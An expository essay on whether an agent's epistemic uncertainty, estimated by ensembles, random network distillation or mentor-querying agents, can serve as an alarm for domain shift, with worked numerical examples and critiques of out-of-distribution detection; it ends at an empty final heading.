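# Uncertainty as a warning of domain shift in decision-making agents

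## Agents, domain shift and kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning can produce agents, which are programs that drive a car or play a game by choosing one action after another. An agent learns from a limited set of situations and will eventually meet others in use. An ordinary trained agent doesn't stop when this happens. It still chooses an action, which may be useless or dangerous. One proposed safeguard is to compute the agent's uncertainty at every step and treat high uncertainty as a sign that the situation is unlike those it learned from, so that something safer can take over. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that parks itself at the side of the road.

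Most of the terms needed to judge this idea come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

### How an agent acts

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, a transition function and a reward. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network. Often the network receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

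Training looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of waiting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The Q-value gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy.

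An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. If a self-driving car drifts a little to the left, its next camera image comes from a little further left, and if no training drive went there, the policy has to act on an unfamiliar image.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify this for agents that learn by copying an expert. If the agent errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps on its own. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, the average would be one mistake per run if mistakes did not affect later inputs, but the upper bound is 100, or one at every step. After its first mistake, the agent is in a situation the expert never visited, where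 the 1% error rate no longer applies. Their remedy was to run the learned policy, have the expert label the states it reached, and retrain on all the data gathered so far.

So an agent can enter unfamiliar conditions through its own actions, even if the world around it hasn't changed. The agent's effect on what it encounters also complicates experiments. For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) could add sensor noise to existing recordings. But to study a jammed engine control, they had to run the agent with the fault in place, because the fault changes where the agent goes next.

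### Domain shift

Domain shift, also called distribution shift, is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Situations like the training data are called in-distribution, and those unlike it are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use driving as an example of several kinds of variation at once in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

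Switching from day to night changes a driving agent's observations. The road and the physics of the car stay the same, but the camera images look different. Such a change can also hide information. In thick fog, for example, the agent may no longer be able to tell which state it is in.

A slippery road changes the dynamics. The transition function is different, so the same braking leads to a different next state. The images may look ordinary until the car brakes.

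Nasvytis and colleagues call changed observations "sensory" anomalies and changed dynamics "semantic" anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adopts their terms, with nightfall as an example of the first and a change in tyre friction as an example of the second. The terms come from image classification, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so "semantic" fits loosely, and "changed observations" and "changed dynamics" are plainer terms. Nasvytis and colleagues also noted that definitions in the field seem to conflict.

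Then there are new levels. Many experiments use games in which a program builds each level from a random number, the seed. In Procgen, a suite of such games from OpenAI, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range that the generator can produce. Researchers often report the generalization gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. (A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so the number means little without the test score beside it.)

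Strictly speaking, testing an agent on new levels does not involve domain shift, because the 200 training levels are a random sample from the same generator that supplies the test levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also draws training and test levels from one distribution. An agent that fails on new levels has failed to generalize from few examples, and training on more levels from the same generator should narrow the gap. Under domain shift, more data from the original domain may do little, as when an agent trained on daytime driving has to drive at night.

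Papers still often discuss all of these together, and Kirk and colleagues group them under zero-shot generalization, meaning performance in new situations without further training. The grouping makes some sense because in each case the policy receives inputs it never trained on, but the difference matters for a warning system. If an agent is about to fail on a new level from the training distribution, an alarm would be useful, but a detector that only checks whether the level comes from that distribution would be correct not to raise one.

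### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data would not reduce it. For example, even after watching a thousand throws of a fair die, nobody can predict the next throw with better than a one-in-six chance of being right.

Suppose someone blindly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. But much of the uncertainty here is about which coin was picked, and a few tosses will nearly settle that. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data and would shrink with more. Some randomness remains even once the coin's identity is clear, since the 90% coin still sometimes lands tails. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also explains that one coin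 can carry both kinds of uncertainty.

The usual way to separate them is by entropy, a measure of unpredictability on which a fair coin toss scores one bit:

total uncertainty = aleatoric part + epistemic part

For the coin of unknown bias, the total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit. Someone who knew which coin it was would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic, and they equal the information that the coin's identity gives about the next toss.

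A bare forecast of "50% heads" hides all this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide at once. It becomes relevant when the agent can refuse, delay or go and find out more, and a warning system exists to offer exactly those options. A crossing where pedestrians always behaved unpredictably in training is uncertain but familiar. An alarm that went off there every morning would soon be useless. What should rise on unfamiliar ground is the epistemic part, and Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, make this one of four requirements for a good estimate. (Another use of the same estimate is as an exploration bonus, an extra reward in training for trying uncertain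 actions.)

The word "reduce" makes the definitions ambiguous. A die obeys mechanics, so its result would be predictable with enough detail about the throw. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore counts a die roll as aleatoric only relative to a model that leaves those details out. Likewise, a better sensor can make an apparently random outcome predictable. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses this by asking anyone who uses the terms to state whether they mean reducible by more data, by more features, or by a richer model.

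For domain shift, the most relevant version of this worry concerns where the data comes from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions. All the training data lies in one region and contains no information about a hidden fact that determines what happens in the other. The uncertainty about the second region therefore remains however much data is added from the first, but a single observation from the second removes it completely. Similarly, a driver would learn a good deal about ice from one skid and almost nothing from another million kilometres on dry asphalt.

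Young also analyses the case where the training data includes occasional visits to the second region. If such visits make up a fraction η of the data, the agent needs on the order of 1/η samples before its uncertainty falls appreciably. At one visit in ten thousand, the first few thousand samples barely reduce it. Defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would reduce therefore has to mean, here, more data from the unfamiliar region.

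### Ensemble disagreement

Engineers have to estimate a neural network's epistemic uncertainty because the network does not output it directly. A common method uses an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task from different starting points or on different samples of the data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles for this purpose, after others had used them mainly to make predictions more accurate. The reasoning is that training makes the networks' predictions agree where there is plenty of data, but they can still differ where there is little.

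Suppose five networks predict the value of a state on a dry road as 10.1, 9.8, 10.0, 10.3 and 9.8. The mean is 10. The differences from the mean are 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.3 and −0.2. Squaring these and averaging gives a variance of 0.036, or a standard deviation of about 0.2.

On an icy road the same five networks answer 4, 9, 10, 13 and 14. The mean is again 10, so anyone who looked only at the average prediction would notice nothing. The differences are now −6, −1, 0, 3 and 4, the variance is 12.4 and the standard deviation about 3.5. That spread is the ensemble disagreement. In symbols, for K networks with predictions μ₁ to μ_K and mean μ, it is

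u = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ)²

Charpentier and colleagues use this formula for Q-values. Each of their networks also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance, and they average those predictions to get the aleatoric estimate. The calculation also works for networks that predict the next state, using the distance between predicted states instead of the difference between two numbers.

Disagreement is still only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because five networks can all make the same mistake and agree on it. Young proved that under one kind of training the spread shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In experiments, the spread fell by three orders of magnitude with no change in the true uncertainty. In another setting, where the networks fit one fixed dataset, the size of the spread depended on the size of their random starting weights, which an engineer chooses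 and which doesn't depend on the road. A value of 12.4 is therefore high or low only in comparison with other values from the same ensemble. Other estimators, such as dropout and density models, need the same kind of comparison.

### Measuring a detector

At each step, a monitor computes a detector score, which is higher for less familiar steps. Ensemble disagreement is one such score. When the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is a true positive if the step is abnormal and a false positive if it is normal.

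The following invented record covers ten steps of driving, with ice from step 7 onwards.

| Step | Road | Score | Alarm at threshold 50 | Alarm at threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 10 | no | no |
| 2 | dry | 20 | no | no |
| 3 | dry | 15 | no | no |
| 4 | dry | 55 | yes | yes |
| 5 | dry | 25 | no | no |
| 6 | dry | 30 | no | yes |
| 7 | ice | 28 | no | yes |
| 8 | ice | 70 | yes | yes |
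| 9 | ice | 80 | yes | yes |
| 10 | ice | 90 | yes | yes |

With the threshold at 50, the monitor catches three of the four icy steps, a true-positive rate of 75%, and raises a false alarm on one of the six dry steps, a false-positive rate of 17%. The icy step it misses is the first, which may be the most important to detect.

Every threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers like a summary that doesn't depend on the threshold, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal step scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The record has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an icy and a dry step. Steps 8, 9 and 10 each outscore all six dry steps, and step 7 outscores four, so the icy step scores higher in 18 + 4 = 22 pairs. The AUROC is 22/24, or about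 0.92.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection shows why that result may be less good than it sounds. This measure is the share of normal steps that get flagged when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. With only four icy steps, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to come down to 28. Steps 4 and 6 then set off false alarms. That is two of the six dry steps, or 33%, which is too many for a car that pulls over at every alarm.

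Comparing such figures across papers takes care because some papers treat the unfamiliar inputs as the "positive" class and others the familiar ones, according to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), for instance, sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and reports the share of abnormal inputs that also pass. On the record above, that threshold is 55 and one icy step in four passes, so the result is 25%. Both papers use the abbreviation FPR95 for their versions.

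Neither version is a practical way to set an alarm, because choosing a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps requires scores from abnormal steps, and there may be none before deployment. Most of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested instead set their threshold at a high percentile of the scores from clean runs.

The invented record also has all its ice at the end, a flaw that real records can share. A score that simply rose over time would have a perfect AUROC on it, even with no connection to ice. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by comparing the scores after a fault with scores from the same time steps of a run without one. In their test on a simulated lunar lander, one detector had a high AUROC before this correction and 0.54 after it, barely better than guessing.

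## Uncertainty as a reason to explore and as a reason to stop

A robot learning in a simulator should try unfamiliar actions, because its data are least informative about them, but a robot helping in an old people's home should avoid them. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draws this contrast and traces both behaviours to the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The behaviours differ because the robots follow different rules for acting on their uncertainty estimates.

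### Three rules for one estimate

In an ensemble of networks that predict Q-values, μ(s,a) is the mean of the predictions for action a in state s, and σ(s,a) is their standard deviation, the square root of the ensemble disagreement. An agent that ignores σ takes the greedy action, the one with the highest mean.

An exploring agent instead takes the action with the highest value of

μ(s,a) + kσ(s,a)

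The second term is the exploration bonus, and k sets its weight. With a well-chosen k, the sum is an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true value is unlikely to exceed. An action can have the highest sum because the networks all predict a high value for it, or because their predictions vary so much that its value might be high. In the second case, the agent tries the action and the networks train on the result, so their predictions converge and the bonus shrinks.

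An exploration bonus only works if it comes from epistemic uncertainty. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) point out in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that an agent using the spread of returns as its bonus would keep choosing the noisiest action, because that bonus would not fade with experience.

Bootstrapped DQN (deep Q-network) explores through Thompson sampling instead of calculating a bonus. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, 2025) defines Thompson sampling as drawing one candidate model at random and acting greedily on it. In Bootstrapped DQN, the candidates are an ensemble of neural networks that predict Q-values. If the networks disagree about an action, some may predict a higher value for it than for the alternatives, and the agent tries the action whenever it draws one of those networks.

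A pessimistic agent subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it, taking the action with the highest μ(s,a) − kσ(s,a). This rule suits offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. If the networks overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the data, an agent learning by trial would soon take the action and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot make that correction, so the uncertainty penalty protects it from such errors.

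The penalty can also stop an agent from learning much. Two offline methods, *MOPO* and *MOBILE*, subtract the penalty from the reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports success rates below 10% for both on nearly all of its tasks, and suggests that such penalties may hinder learning when rewards are sparse, meaning that almost every step earns nothing.

An uncertainty alarm does not change the policy. The monitor computes σ(s,a) for the action the policy has already chosen and compares it with a threshold. The agent takes that action unless σ(s,a) exceeds the threshold, in which case something other than the policy takes over.

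### Two worked examples

Suppose five value networks make these predictions for two actions, A and B, in the same state.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Network 3 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Network 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 1.43 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 2.06 | 3.33 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.47 |

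With k = 1, the explorer takes B and the pessimist takes A. Bootstrapped DQN takes B if it draws network 2 or network 4, which happens 40% of the time. An ordinary trained policy takes A, because A has the higher mean. A monitor with a threshold of 1 then reads 0.06 and raises no alarm. That seems right, since the agent isn't about to take the action the networks disagree about.

If A's predictions change to 0.1, 4.1, 1.1, 3.1 and 1.6 while B's stay the same, A's mean is still 2.0, but its standard deviation is now 1.43, the same as B's. The explorer compares 3.43 with 3.33 and takes A. The pessimist compares 0.57 with 0.47 and also takes A. Both actions receive the same bonus or penalty, so the agents choose as if there were no uncertainty. Even bootstrapped DQN always takes A, because each of its networks rates A 0.1 higher than B. But the monitor raises the alarm because the standard deviation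 is 1.43.

The second case is plausible. In a problem with one state and two actions, van der Vaart and colleagues found strongly correlated values for the two actions, as they expected, because both led to the same next state. Similarly, whether a car brakes or coasts on an icy road, the networks might disagree about everything that happens next.

Exploration therefore depends on differences in uncertainty between the available actions, while an alarm depends on the absolute level. Adding the same amount to every σ would not change the agent's choices when exploring, but it could trigger the alarm at every step. An estimator that has helped agents explore well may therefore still get the absolute level badly wrong.

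### What a wrong estimate costs

An engineer can still use one estimate for both jobs. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) proposes this for an agent that controls equipment such as generators and batteries in a local electricity network. During training, epistemic uncertainty about the return encourages the agent to explore. Once the agent is in use, a conservative optimization program takes over if the same uncertainty exceeds a threshold for the agent's chosen action. Zhang intends this to catch conditions such as heatwaves, storm damage and false data from attackers.

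If an agent's uncertainty estimate for an action is too high during training, the agent wastes some time on an action it can learn little from, but each attempt supplies data that brings the estimate down. Exploration doesn't correct an estimate that is too low, because the agent never tries the action. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that overconfident models usually get stuck in suboptimal policies. Still, if training takes place in a simulator, either error results in a slow run or a mediocre policy, and engineers can discover both before anyone relies on the agent.

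Engineers usually freeze the networks after training, so the networks no longer learn from experience. If the uncertainty estimate is too high at a harmless junction, the monitor will stop the car there every time, unless someone collects the false alarms and retrains the networks on them. If the estimate is too low, the car drives on, and the first sign of the mistake may be an accident. This is one reason to judge estimates separately in training and in testing, as Charpentier and colleagues do.

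### Random network distillation

An ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member needs training. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019 as a way to make agents explore, trains only one network besides the agent's own.

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This is the target network, and its outputs have no meaning.
2. Create a second network, the predictor, with different random weights.
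3. In every state the agent visits, train the predictor to reproduce the target's output.
4. To score a state, feed it to both networks and measure how far apart their outputs are.

If each network has K outputs, gᵢ for the target and fᵢ for the predictor, the usual score for an input x is

e(x) = (1/K) Σ (fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))²

Suppose the target and the predictor each produce a single number. In some state the target gives 0.8 and the untrained predictor gives 0.2, so the score, which is the squared difference, is 0.36. After many visits to that state the predictor might give 0.79, and the score falls to 0.0001. In a state unlike any the agent has visited, the predictor hasn't been trained on similar inputs, so the difference tends to stay large. An exploring agent receives the score as a bonus, which rewards it for visiting new states and shrinks as they become familiar. Randomness in the environment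 doesn't keep the bonus high, because the target always gives the same output for the same input.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected RND score matches the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In that limit, the ensemble's variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the values the networks learned to predict there, so a random target works as well as a real one. The proof doesn't cover networks of ordinary width, although in a small experiment the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks grew wider.

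RND scores only the present state, whereas disagreement about Q-values also reflects what might happen later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) extends the two-network idea to Q-values and tests it by letting an agent reject tasks, then measuring its return on one of the tasks it kept. Each task was to go to a door of a given colour. The agent learned offline from records of an otherwise expert policy that systematically failed in some cases, such as when the door was on the north wall. The agent had to recognize when its own plan would depart from what the records covered. Checking whether the starting situation was new would not have been enough, because most combinations of task and layout appeared somewhere in the records.

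### From exploration bonus to alarm in Breakout

Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tried RND as an alarm on a trained agent. They trained the agent to play Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game, for 20 million steps on a black background. They trained the RND networks alongside it on the same states, but the RND scores did not influence how it played. The RND networks received the policy's learned image features instead of raw pixels, because Selby and Staley mainly wanted to detect changes that would affect the agent's behaviour.

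They then changed the background to one of six shades of grey and recorded 100 episodes with each. With standard RND, the average scores on the different backgrounds overlapped too much to tell them apart. Selby and Staley suspected that the predictor was extrapolating too well, so that it matched the target even on shades it hadn't been trained on. This might help an agent explore, since a slight change in grey is hardly worth investigating, but it makes an alarm miss the shift.

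To fix this, they made the target harder to extrapolate by replacing the fixed network's output p with sin(βp). With β = 3, a change in p from 0 to 0.5 moves the new target from 0 to almost 1, so a small change in the input can change the predictor's target more. The predictor also has more trouble learning the familiar states. They tried eight settings of β from 1 to 10, and β = 3 separated the backgrounds best.

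Selby and Staley chose that setting using the same background changes they later tested the alarm on, a limitation they acknowledge. An engineer who doesn't know which shift is coming can't tune a detector this way. The experiment shows that RND could be made sensitive to these greys, but not whether β = 3 would help with anything else.

The scores were still too noisy for a decision at a single step. To calibrate them, Selby and Staley ran 250 episodes on the normal background, averaged the score over each episode, and took the mean m and standard deviation s of those averages. During a new episode, a Kalman filter, which revises a running estimate as each noisy measurement arrives, estimated what that episode's average would be. They converted the estimate into a "decision metric" in two steps:

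z = |estimate − m| / s

d = 2(1 − Φ(z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose m is 0.10, s is 0.02 and the current estimate is 0.16. Then z = 3 and d = 0.0027, which means that only about 3 in 1,000 normal episodes should have an average this far from the usual one. A raw RND score of 0.16 means nothing outside one particular pair of networks, but d has the same interpretation in any game. (Choosing the value of d at which to stop the agent is a separate problem.)

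Selby and Staley showed an episode on the darkest grey, the one most like the training background, in which d crossed 0.005 after about 50 steps. The metric clearly indicated a shift on the lighter greys. They gave example episodes but no detection or false-alarm rates, and they didn't report whether the agent played any worse on grey. The smoothing also delays the warning, and 50 steps may be a long delay in a car. Since the filter estimates one average for a whole episode, a change halfway through would have to outweigh all the normal steps before it.

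*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a similar reuse of RND, but trains the networks on a few successful runs of a finished robot policy. A low score therefore means that the situation resembles a successful run. In the Breakout experiment, a low score could also mean that the situation resembled the agent's early, clumsy attempts, because the RND training data included those too.

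### One estimator in both tests

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, tested a new uncertainty estimator on both exploration and shift detection. The method aims to estimate the variance of a large ensemble without training one. A single network learns how similar the training inputs are to any given query, using a neural network's measure of similarity. The estimate starts from a high prior uncertainty about the query and subtracts the confidence that the training data provide. If the query is unlike all the training data, little is subtracted and the estimate stays high.

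To test exploration, they used mazes in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, where the agent got a reward only for reaching the goal. They ran three versions with ten random seeds each. Only the agent with the new estimator as its bonus found the goal in every run, and RND was the next best.

To test shift detection, they trained image classifiers on one of four sets of small pictures, such as handwritten digits or items of clothing, and checked whether uncertainty was higher on the other sets and on distorted pictures. The average AUROC was 0.923 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.940 for an ensemble of fifteen, 0.944 for RND and 0.966 for the new method. A variant reached 0.986, but its training used unlabelled pictures from the shifted sets, which would not be available when monitoring for an unknown shift.

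The new method beat RND at both exploration and shift detection, which is some evidence that a better uncertainty estimate helps with both. But the experiments tested exploration with a game-playing agent and shift detection with image classifiers. They didn't include a trained maze agent in an altered maze, which is the case a safety monitor has to handle. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold fixed in advance would work.

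According to *probly* (2026), researchers most commonly use shift detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates, which should be higher on unfamiliar inputs. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) found an exception when they trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five showed a house number. The house numbers clustered among the images with the highest total uncertainty. But their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the ordinary photographs, and a threshold that rejected them would also have rejected many valid photographs.

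Aldomà and colleagues also point out that when an ensemble of M classifiers measures epistemic uncertainty by entropy, the result cannot exceed log M, or about 2.3 bits for five networks. A moderate shift and an extreme one may therefore produce similar readings. The variance of Q-values has no such limit, so this objection doesn't apply directly to the value networks in the worked examples. The overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs could occur with either measure.

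### Asking instead of trying

An agent that is uncertain about an action during learning can ask for help instead of trying the action or avoiding it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a theoretical agent that can ask a mentor to choose an action on its behalf. The mentor may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

At every step, the agent considers many world-models, each a full hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, and updates the probability of each using what it has learned.

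1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of the total, say 95%. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the sine function.)
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return among the models it kept. Call that worst-case return Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the return X that such a mentor would get in such a world.
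4. It asks the mentor to act if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero.

Without the mentor, the agent could get stuck. An untested action looks terrible under some model it hasn't ruled out, so it never takes the action and never rules out the model. An optimistic agent, which plans for the best case in order to explore, would escape by trying the action. Cohen and Hutter's agent was inspired by one of this kind, but theirs escapes by watching what happens when the mentor acts.

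Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

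Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, perhaps a catastrophe that nobody thought to describe to the agent. Imagine a world-model that agrees with the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or asks the mentor.

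If w is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start, the chance that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

With w = 0.001 and β = 0.95, the formula gives −49, which guarantees nothing. Raising β to 0.99999 gives 0.99. A strong guarantee can therefore require extreme pessimism, and w is likely to be smaller for more obscure catastrophes.

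The agent's rule for asking resembles both uses of uncertainty in the worked examples. As in exploration, it makes a comparison: X − Y measures how much better the mentor might do than the agent can count on doing itself. The condition Y = 0 is an absolute threshold, like an alarm, and is met when every available policy looks worthless in the worst case. Unlike a frozen policy with a monitor, this agent learns from each intervention, so it eventually stops asking.

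The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Protection from a catastrophe also depends on a mentor who wouldn't cause it. The calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

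## The inference from high uncertainty to danger

Cohen and Hutter could prove that their idealized agent is unlikely to cause a new kind of catastrophe on its own. An uncertainty alarm on an ordinary trained network comes with no such proof. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Training lowers the agent's epistemic uncertainty in situations the data covered and leaves it high elsewhere.
2. The number the monitor computes, such as ensemble disagreement, tracks that uncertainty.
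3. Unfamiliar situations are where the agent acts badly.
4. The number rises while there is still time to do something.

Testing the claim about training requires a case where the true uncertainty can be calculated, as in Young's example with two regions. To test whether the monitor's number tracks that uncertainty, a researcher can train an agent on a known set of situations, freeze it, and check whether the number is higher in new ones. A high AUROC supports both claims, but a researcher can't tell from a low one which claim failed.

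The evidence for whether an agent acts badly in unfamiliar situations is its record of returns and crashes there, compared with its record in familiar ones. Uncertainty estimates do not measure how well it acts. An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback, such as braking, to work. If a car needs 60 metres to stop, an alarm 40 metres before the obstacle comes too late, however accurate it is.

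Even good evidence for each premise may not show that an alarm is useful. Suppose an agent meets 100 situations, 20 of them unfamiliar. The agent fails in 10 unfamiliar situations, and the monitor raises an alarm in 10 unfamiliar situations. There are no failures or alarms in the other 80. Every alarm then correctly detects an unfamiliar situation, and every failure happens in one. But the alarms could all occur in the 10 unfamiliar situations that the agent handles well, and then the monitor would catch no failures. To rule this out, an experiment has to record alarms and failures in the same situations.

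### Unfamiliar, uncertain, mistaken, harmful

The argument involves four properties that are easy to confuse. A situation is unfamiliar if the training data contained little like it. It is uncertain if the agent's predictions are spread out or disagree. An action is mistaken if a better one was available, and harmful if it does damage.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes a shift in the data from uncertainty about where one model is competent. A model can make poor predictions on a rare input even when the distribution hasn't changed.

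Four hard cases pull the properties apart.

| Case | Unfamiliar? | Uncertain? | Mistaken? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background colour that changes nothing | yes | perhaps | no | no |
| Known gamble with a bad tail | no | about the outcome, not the odds | no | sometimes |
| Two equally good actions | no | about which to take, not their value | no | no |
| New object the network ignores | yes | no | perhaps | perhaps |

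An alarm that responds to any novelty will also respond to harmless changes, such as a new background colour. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) imagine a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, and argue that its detector should be insensitive to them too. In their simulations of a drone avoiding obstacles, two standard detectors based on the policy network's outputs were triggered by changes that did not affect how well the drone flew.

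Suppose a gamble earns 10 with probability 99% and loses 500 with probability 1%, so its expected value is 4.9. The only alternative is a certain 4. An agent that has seen this gamble a hundred thousand times has learned the odds, so its value networks all predict about 4.9, with almost no disagreement. It takes the gamble, which is correct given its reward, but one time in a hundred the result is terrible. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would pick up this risk, because the standard deviation of the outcome is about 51. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty correctly does not go off, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the gamble.

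A monitor that measures the entropy of a policy can raise a false alarm when two actions are equally good. For example, a car's policy may assign a 50% probability to passing a rock on the left and 50% to passing it on the right. The entropy is then one bit, the highest possible for two actions, even though the car has encountered many rocks and both sides are safe. A monitor that measures disagreement among value networks would not raise an alarm if the networks all gave both actions the same value.

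An object that the network ignores is the most worrying case. If nothing in a network responds to a new object, the network's output is the same as if the object were absent, and so is any uncertainty computed from that output. A game agent that runs confidently past a coin because coins were elsewhere in training poses a related problem. How much a missed object matters depends on the object. Sinha and colleagues point out that a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed than if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

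### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty-based detection conflates being uncertain with being out-of-distribution. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its known labels fits an input, not whether the input came from the training distribution. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for correctly judging the latter.

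In one demonstration, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently classified pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for dogs overlapped entirely with its scores for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups. The features that separate trucks from cars happened to fit dogs as well, and the training task didn't require the network to learn any others.

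The opposite error comes from familiar images that are hard to label. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, but many of the photographs show things from several categories at once. A network divides its probability among those categories, much as a policy does between two equally good actions. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ones from outside the 1,000 categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

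They also measured how many unfamiliar images go unnoticed. They tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the probability of the top label as the score, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too. With three other scores computed from the networks' outputs, the averages were also over 60%.

The results for text were worse. BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did so with 96.3% accuracy. At the same kind of threshold, about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions passed as familiar, as did 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. But the caption pairs pose the same task that BART was trained on, and it may well have judged many of them correctly, in which case an alarm would have been pointless for those pairs.

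Using a network's internal features instead of its output doesn't always help. In a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector that measured distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The same problem can affect any monitor whose only input is a policy's learned features. Random network distillation had only this input in Selby and Staley's Breakout experiment.

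### Larger models and better estimates

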